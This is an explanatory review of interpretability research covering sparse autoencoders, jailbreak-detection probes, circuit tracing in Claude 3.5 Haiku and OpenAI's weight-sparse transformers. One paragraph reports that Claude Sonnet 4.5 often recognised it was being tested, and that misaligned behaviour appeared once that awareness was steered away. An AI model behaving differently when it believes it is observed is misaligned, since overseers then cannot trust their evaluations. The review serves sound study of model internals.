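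The team then trained ordinary linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which removes the limit on the number of latents. These probes scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the real activations for familiar prompts and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The original SAEs had therefore discarded some of the information that mattered most for detecting new jailbreaks. Even so, Smith and colleagues came to doubt that a perfect SAE would have outperformed a probe on the real activations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a probe that draws on thousands of directions has an advantage.

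A broader test had a similar result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used Gemma Scope on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they chose whichever method did best on validation data. When they added SAE probes to five standard methods, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the final test fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful gain when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabeled. They often did worse than simple probes when the test data differed from the training data, for instance because it was in another language. Two of the five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind test, so the two studies are not fully independent.

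SAEs did help Smith and colleagues in one way, by revealing a flaw in their data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions. They noticed because a latent for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the others so well. The team fixed the data before the final comparison, which presumably improved the linear probe too.

### From reverse engineering to practical tests

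Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. They still wanted research into what holds SAEs back, and they did not call them useless.

Google DeepMind's team went further in December 2025 and gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now chooses problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence safe, finds a measurable task on current models to stand in for each one, and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda, who leads the team, had told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July that SAEs had fallen short of early expectations.

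The team mainly regretted spending much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error at a given sparsity without knowing how much a lower error mattered. The error also showed no sign of going away, and larger SAEs kept finding new concepts in what smaller ones had missed. The team had enough compute to train hundreds of dictionaries at once, so a shortage of compute was less of a problem than not knowing whether the results were any good.

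They also pointed to Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests, but it often recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for that awareness, misaligned behavior appeared in about 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

The new approach could miss discoveries that nobody can justify pursuing in advance. The team conceded that undirected science might produce the most important insights. Its members disagreed about how much of it to do, but they still thought the field was doing too much.

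### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers had mostly tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In the failed tests, the researcher names a concept first and then tries to detect it or steer with it. An SAE is at a disadvantage there because it computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain more information than the activations do. But a probe can't help a researcher who doesn't know what to look for. An SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts, from which the researcher can pick those related to some outcome.

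Mistakes also matter less in discovery. Suppose a researcher uses a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks, but the latent is active on only half of such headlines. It would be a poor detector, but the hypothesis is still useful because the researcher can have a language model label all the headlines and test it without using the latent again.

Movva and colleagues had tested this on data such as news headlines and speeches in Congress. They trained an SAE on embeddings (vectors that each summarize a text), selected the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe each one as a hypothesis. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with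 Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so the selection can account for factors the researcher already knows about.

These results are good evidence that SAEs can find patterns in text, but weaker evidence that they explain models, because a pattern in headlines doesn't show how a network works. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes a little closer to explaining models, with a method that can compare two models' answers. The method counts how often each latent is active in two sets of documents and turns the largest differences into hypotheses.

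The DeepMind team's own best example comes from researchers they supervised, who were using SAEs to study hallucinations. The researchers came across latents that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about the person or thing in the prompt, though no one had trained the SAEs to find them. By steering with these latents, they could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to an easy question.

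Simple methods can sometimes lead to discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same kinds of dataset flaws by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the passages it scored highest. But this method requires a labeled dataset, so it doesn't replace a search that starts with no concept in mind.

### What outside researchers did with the dictionaries

The releases let other groups avoid most of the compute such work needs. Kantamneni's team could run its main experiments on Gemma 2 9B without training a single SAE. The choice of what to release also limited the comparisons other groups could make. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used Gemma Scope as the standard for judging a model's own MLP units. The team could include transcoders for the 2B model but knew of no public ones for the 9B model.

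Gemma Scope 2 filled that kind of gap for Gemma 3. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) used its transcoders, and others that different groups had released for Llama and Qwen models, to study models with up to 27 billion parameters. The paper concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If that is right, part of the compute used to build these dictionaries went into finding units that the models already had.

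## Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary lists features but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing those connections on a single prompt and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it has since replaced. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the case studies.

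### Replacing the MLP layers with readable parts

To trace a circuit, researchers need features whose effects on each other are easy to calculate, which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't provide. An MLP lies between an SAE feature in one layer and an SAE feature in the next. The first feature affects many of the MLP's neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so the first feature's effect on the second depends on everything else that is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) avoided this problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* by replacing an MLP's neurons with transcoders, so researchers don't have to trace effects through the neurons.

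Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to later layers as well as their own. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths and the rebuilt MLP output are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ holds the reading vectors of the features in layer $\ell$, and $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that features in layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. Training minimizes the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

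Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) write to many layers because models often strengthen the same feature in one layer after another. The team gave an 18-layer research model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced its answer with per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer. One path ran through a chain of seven steps that all represented Copenhagen. The CLT replaced this chain with features in layer 1, and the average path from the prompt to the answer shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

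The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, and the team trained it on about 16 billion tokens. On average, 235 features were active per token, and the normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

The team substituted the CLT for every MLP and called the result a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The team had chosen prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

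A model that disagrees with the original half the time is unreliable for explaining any particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which are how heavily each head weights each earlier token, and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream before each layer. They hold these values fixed in the corrected model. At every layer and token, they also add a constant, called an error node, equal to the original MLP output minus the rebuilt one. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

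### Building and pruning an attribution graph

Once the attention patterns and scaling factors are fixed, only additions and multiplications by constants lie between one feature's output and another's input. The direct effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is therefore

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route, through the residual stream and the attention heads, by which the output of $s$ reaches the reading vector of $t$. All the effects on $t$ add up to its total input. Suppose that a feature promoting "Austin" has a threshold of 2 and receives 1.6 from a Texas feature, 0.9 from a feature for capitals and −0.2 from an error node. Its total input is 2.3, so it is active, and a researcher can see that it would not have been active without the Texas feature.

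An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. A ten-token prompt with 235 active features per token has 2,350 feature nodes and up to 2.8 million connections between them. Calculating the connections takes roughly one backward pass through the model per node.

The researchers then prune the graph by ranking nodes by their influence on the output. They ignore the signs of the effects and scale those arriving at each node so that they sum to 1. If $\hat{A}$ is the resulting table of direct effects, then $\hat{A}^2$ gives the effects along two-step paths, and the total over paths of every length is

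$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

The team kept the nodes that accounted for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the connections that accounted for about 98% of what remained. This typically left a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections, which could still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers label the features by reading the texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

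The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original model. The researchers usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength and check whether other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues warn that part of this test is nearly certain to succeed, because the direct effect of one feature on the next depends on the same fixed weights used to build the graph. Effects further along the path can differ from the prediction, and Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's answer.

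### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have inferred that the state was Texas and then recalled its capital, or it could have memorized that Dallas and Austin go together in sentences like this one. Templeton's team had found plausible intermediate features for a similar question about Kobe Bryant, but only as a list. An attribution graph also contains the connections between features.

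In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that Lindsey and colleagues labeled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activated a "say Austin" group, which raised the probability of "Austin". The Dallas features also had direct connections to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. The team concluded that Haiku had used both the two-step inference and a shortcut.

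They then inhibited one group of features at a time. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku continued with words that weren't names of capitals.

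In the most convincing test, the team swapped features between two prompts. They graphed the same question about Oakland and found California features where the Dallas graph had Texas features. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital. The intervention had to be stronger when the replacement for Texas wasn't a US state.

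Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so the team had to use negative strengths instead. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. So although the swap shows that Haiku used a representation of Texas, the graph may omit other things Haiku used.

### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", several words before the rhyme. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only at the end of the second line.

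To test this, the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green" at each position in turn. This affected the final word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the features.

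For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had two main routes. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other used only the last digits and had a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which promoted answers ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which did not appear in the graph.

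When the team suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku's answer changed to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This is only partial confirmation, because when they suppressed the features for a final 9, Haiku answered 91, where the same logic would give 92. A test on ordinary text gave a clearer result. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. When the team replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku changed the year from 1995 to 1998.

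### What the graphs leave out

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they explained only a small part of what Haiku was doing. Anthropic said a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. It said it would have to improve the method, and perhaps use AI to help read the results, before it could study the thousands of words in a modern model's chain of reasoning.

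The method takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that were active on the correct option, but it didn't show how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct. They called their graphs essentially useless for prompts like this one.

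Reconstruction error can also hide a mechanism. Haiku refused a malware request whose letters had been scrambled. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no inputs to trace, so the researchers couldn't find out what had led to the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they can miss cases where a model gives an answer because one feature has suppressed another.

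The replacement model may work differently from the original even where a graph looks complete. The team tested this by making the same change in the 18-layer model and its replacement and comparing the results. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of features are less trustworthy than short ones.

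### Why a cross-layer transcoder takes so much compute

Like the cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 3, Anthropic's has a parameter count that grows with the square of the number of layers. Suppose the model has $L$ layers and a residual stream of width $d$, and the CLT has $F$ features per layer. Features in the first layer write to $L$ layers, features in the second write to $L-1$, and so on down to 1. The parameter counts are

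$$\text{encoders: } L F d, \qquad \text{decoders: } F d\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a 64-layer model needs 2,080 decoder blocks of $F \times d$ parameters, whereas separate per-layer transcoders need 64. Including encoders, the CLT has nearly 17 times as many parameters as the per-layer transcoders for the same number of features.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated training costs for two open models:

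| Model | Features | Training tokens | FLOP | H100-hours at 50% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 3,844 |

The formula gives the CLT for the 2B model about 67 billion parameters, some 25 times as many as the model itself. The compute estimate for the 9B model is 18 times higher, although that model is only about 3.5 times larger. The estimate uses 2.5 times as many features and three times as many tokens, and each feature takes 2.4 times as many parameters because the model has more layers and a wider residual stream.

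Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's dimensions or the compute used to train its cross-layer transcoder (CLT). For a hypothetical model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, a CLT with 30 million features would have about 8 trillion parameters. Training it on 16 billion tokens would take about $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 440,000 H100-hours at the same efficiency.

Ameisen and colleagues still considered CLTs worth the compute. At equal training compute, CLTs matched per-layer transcoders on some measures and outperformed them on others, because they needed fewer features in total. Skipping inactive features, as Google DeepMind later did for Gemma 3, could in principle also cut the FLOP by a factor of up to $L/2$, but Anthropic had not done this.

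In November 2026 a team led by researchers at ByteDance reported training CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK*). They made each training step 2.9 times faster on 128 GPUs by skipping the inactive features and dividing the decoder differently among their chips.

They also let the number of active features in the CLT vary by layer. A standard TopK rule would keep 10 per layer for each token, but some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others, so their rule keeps the 360 strongest features across all 36 layers. Most of the middle layers got 12 to 14 active features, and the last layer averaged fewer than one. This left 27.07% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.64% for 10 per layer and 32.17% for Anthropic's JumpReLU design, which used 452 active features. Most of the improvement over JumpReLU therefore came from using TopK,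 and pooling the layers added a little more.

Doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 76 times as many features, well beyond the fourfold range that Zhuo and colleagues tested. Their largest CLT had about 94 billion parameters by the formula above, and they write that they didn't train larger ones because of the compute required.

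### Transcoders that skip steps

A CLT can also misrepresent the model because its features can write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this on a tiny network whose circuit the researchers had built by hand. The network takes four yes-or-no inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two differ. Its first layer compares each pair, and its second layer combines the two results. A CLT trained on this network reproduced every output perfectly without using any features in the second layer. The CLT's first-layer features detected particular combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. Anyone reading the resulting graph would think the network solved the problem in one step.

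The sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of each feature's writing vectors, so one feature that writes to two layers incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features. The same kind of reduction in the penalty causes feature absorption in sparse autoencoders.

In real models the evidence is weaker, because nobody knows the true circuit. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in CLT graphs came from features in the first two layers, whereas in per-layer graphs it built up steadily through the model. The two methods can also support different conclusions. When the model continued a standard software license with the word "sell", the per-layer graph contained general features for lists of verbs as well as some memorization, but the CLT graph seemed to show only memorization.

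This bias only removes steps, so it is no reason to doubt that Haiku used Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. But it makes the direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" harder to interpret, because that connection could be a real shortcut or the route through Texas with the middle step missing. Lower reconstruction error wouldn't distinguish the two, since the CLT for the tiny network showed this bias with no error.

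### Planning in smaller models

Other groups have repeated much of this work on open models. In May 2025, Anthropic released a software library for doing this, announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. The library first supported per-layer transcoders, including those from Gemma Scope, and later CLTs. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interactive attribution graphs, reports that such work reproduced many of the original findings.

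Planning has been harder to reproduce. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for it in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Using existing per-layer transcoders, they ran their experiments in about one day on a single Nvidia H200 chip. They counted an internal representation as a plan only if it caused the model both to produce a particular later word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

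The simplest test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model output "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always output "a". In the larger models, features for "accountant" (the planning features) activated features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had been wrong.

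The models planned much less when writing couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme didn't fit it any better than the original words had. These models could choose a rhyme in advance, but unlike Haiku, they mostly didn't build the line toward it.

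In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the line-break experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Changing features at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. Changing them worked only at the very end of the prompt, usually on the last token before the rhyming word. In case the transcoders lacked the right features, Jacopin also copied the entire residual stream at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. Jacopin interprets the result as limiting where Anthropic's finding applies rather than refuting it. This interpretation fits Hanna and Ameisen's evidence that planning increases with model size.

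Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the rhyming experiment on Haiku from start to finish, because both the model and its transcoder are private. The natural next step would be to study open models larger than 14 billion parameters, but Hanna and Ameisen note a lack of open transcoders for large models.

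## OpenAI's models trained with sparse weights

Dictionaries and transcoders approximate a finished model, and whatever they fail to reconstruct stays unexplained. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried instead to train a model that is easy to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they forced nearly all of a language model's weights (the parameters that connect its units) to be zero. Leo Gao, who led the project, was also the first author of the paper on the GPT-4 dictionary.

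In an ordinary (dense) transformer, each neuron connects to every coordinate of the residual stream. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a sparse alternative with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept over hundreds of coordinates. The missing connections are weights of zero, and rotating the residual stream would make them nonzero. This gives individual coordinates a reason to be meaningful that they lack in a dense model.

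### How training keeps the weights at zero

The team trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code generated by GPT-4 models. Most of the transformers had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Training starts with no weights forced to zero. After each update, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction it keeps usually shrinks over the first half of training, down to about 1 in 1,000 for the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the program still updates it at every step and keeps the new value if it is large enough.

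The team also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero. They left one part dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

### Isolating the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node in the network an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training text, so it can't carry information about the prompt.

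A second round of training then adjusts only the switches, to minimize the task error plus a penalty for every node left on. The team usually looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The results depended heavily on the settings, so the team ran this search 256 times for each combination of model and task.

One task is to close a string with the right quotation mark. After `print("hello`, the next token should be `")`, and after `print('hello` it should be `')`. The tokenizer treats the opening parenthesis and quotation mark as one token, either `("` or `('`. The circuit works as follows:

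1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and is positive on both opening tokens. Another neuron classifies them and is positive on `("` but negative on `('`. Each writes its result to its own coordinate of the residual stream.
2. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the detector's coordinate to decide where to attend and the classifier's coordinate to decide what to copy.
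3. At the last token, the head copies the classifier's value from the opening token. A positive value raises the score of `")` and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the match scores. If the opening token scores 6 and each of 20 other tokens scores 0, the opening token gets $e^6/(e^6+20)$, or about 95%, of the head's attention, so the words inside the string have little effect.

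The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It does the task almost perfectly with every other node switched off, and switching off those 12 nodes instead makes performance collapse. Its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 the circuit uses. The team therefore hopes researchers could find circuits like this one by reading the weights, without starting from a task.

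Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested, so that the model can close it with `]` or `]]`. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.05 among 40, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The sparse model's failures are strong evidence for the explanation because they occurred in the full model, with nothing switched off.

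Reading the weights alone probably wouldn't have been enough to understand the bracket circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and other parts that the team left out of its description have 1,217 more. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

### Smaller circuits and weaker models

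On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training text. Making a model of a given size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. A wider model spreads those connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer of them on average.

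The team couldn't continue this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Training on more text didn't solve the problem, since it improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes going past that size as challenging.

Small circuits are also only a proxy for understanding. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights instead. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. They counted a weight as interpretable only if the rule held up on ten new samples of text. By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model were interpretable,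 compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. A fairer comparison, between two models with the same architecture and training text, gave 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description.

### Circuits that the model may not use

The search for a small circuit can create behavior that the full model doesn't have, evidently because switching off thousands of nodes leaves enough freedom to do so. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori trained sparse models on children's stories and mostly reproduced OpenAI's main result. Drori then invented a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Training wouldn't teach a model to do this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95%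 accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

In another test, the model had to finish sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "her". All the examples used for the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was also right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. But the search often returned a circuit that got nearly all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

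Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits but may also have made them less faithful. Drori concludes that the search for circuits is flawed, which leaves open whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their test of faithfulness was imperfect. The bracket circuit is more convincing than most because it predicted new mistakes by the model.

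### Why sparse models take so much compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3. If the same ratio held for GPT-3, training such a model would take between $3 \times 10^{25}$ and $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The lower figure is about 21 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, or about three months on 10,000 H100s.

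The main reason is that chips gain little speed from the zeros. Most of an H100's speed comes from its tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time. A block of 128 by 256 holds 32,768 weights, of which only about 33 would be nonzero in the sparsest models, so nearly all the work is multiplying by zero. The chip's other cores can skip the zeros, but together they are about 16 times slower. The team found them faster than the tensor cores only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Nvidia's chips can also multiply matrices faster when at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero, but at most twice as fast.

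Better software for skipping zeros would help less with training than with running the model. Training involves three calculations of about equal size: the forward pass, the backward pass through the layers, and the update for each weight. The first two can skip the zeros, but the third has to include the zeroed weights because the program uses the updates to decide which weights to keep. Even if the first two took no time, training would be only about three times faster. The team thinks approximations could reduce the third calculation, but it didn't pursue them because they would have slowed its research.

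Gao and colleagues don't expect specialized chips to close the gap. A chip built for dense weights can pass numbers along fixed routes, but one built for sparse weights needs wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, which takes up space. They conclude that their method can't feasibly produce a readable frontier model or fully explain an existing one.

### Bridges to an existing dense model

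The team's partial solution is to train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connect the two with bridges. Before every attention and MLP block, a bridge's encoder maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and its decoder maps them back. In effect, each bridge is a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations.

Training rewards accurate translation between the dense and sparse models, and it also rewards hybrids of the two that behave like the dense one. For example, a hybrid might run the first three blocks of the dense model, translate the result and finish in the sparse model. Each of the eight blocks in a four-layer model could come from either model, so there are 256 possible combinations. The team trained only on those that switch models once.

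OpenAI's researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the matching sparse model, they found a coordinate that classified quotation marks as single or double. They changed it from "double" to "single" and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat `return True` like `while True` and add a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests show that the two models represent some of the same information, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit.

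It can be hard to tell whether two models share a circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. Many attention heads had tied scores, and the large overlap they first measured between the heads used by the two versions fell sharply when they broke the ties at random.

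A bridge also doesn't avoid the extra compute that sparse training needs, since it still requires a sparse model comparable in capability to the dense one. Gao and colleagues suggest bridging only a narrow range of behavior, such as deception or refusals.

### Sparse activations and other readable designs

It takes less compute to leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons can be active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina did this in *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), with a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active ones write to the residual stream. Given descriptions of what activated each neuron, a language model could predict which new texts would activate it with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer of the sparse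 model's neurons were enough to reproduce its prediction almost fully, and the median was 12. Ordinary neurons may be more useful than the 61% figure suggests, since Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one to reach the same loss. It also has to calculate every neuron's activation to find the top eight, so its MLP layers take several times as much compute. This is still far less extra compute than sparse weights require, but each neuron keeps all its connections, so it is harder to trace by hand.

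Korznikov and colleagues mainly wanted a model with known true units on which to test other methods. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving both the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity. On average, the closest match to a neuron's true writing vector had a cosine similarity of 0.71 in the transcoder and 0.47 in the SAE. This favors transcoders, but neither method recovered the vectors exactly.

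They also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed roughly 150 sparse ones, and the team found one that combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Representing many features with fewer neurons can thus produce polysemantic neurons in a model of real text, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

Other groups have worked with much larger models by making only one part of them readable. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained OLMo-7B, a finished model with 7 billion parameters, so that each token drew on far fewer earlier ones. The model kept 0.44% of its attention connections, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the models and tasks they studied, circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges. The method could help with attribution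 graphs, which don't explain why a head attends where it does, but it leaves the MLP layers as they were.

The company Guide Labs trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to pass information through a list of over 33,000 named concepts just before it produces its output. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report that it scores within about 10% of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, and that the penalty for adding the concepts didn't grow with scale. A user can see which concepts contributed to an answer, but an ordinary dense transformer computes those concepts, so this reveals much less about the model's computation than OpenAI's circuits do.

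No published model with sparse weights, or with sparse activations designed to be readable, is anywhere near frontier size. Sheng and Fu's sparse models have about 416 million weights, of which at most 90% are zero. The Sparse Transformer is smaller, and Korznikov and colleagues write that it can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

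## Translating Claude's activations into text

Researchers who use dictionaries, attribution graphs or sparse circuits still have to work out what each unit means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to train a language model to write the description for them. The Anthropic team's natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a single activation vector into a few short passages of English.

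### From an activation to text and back

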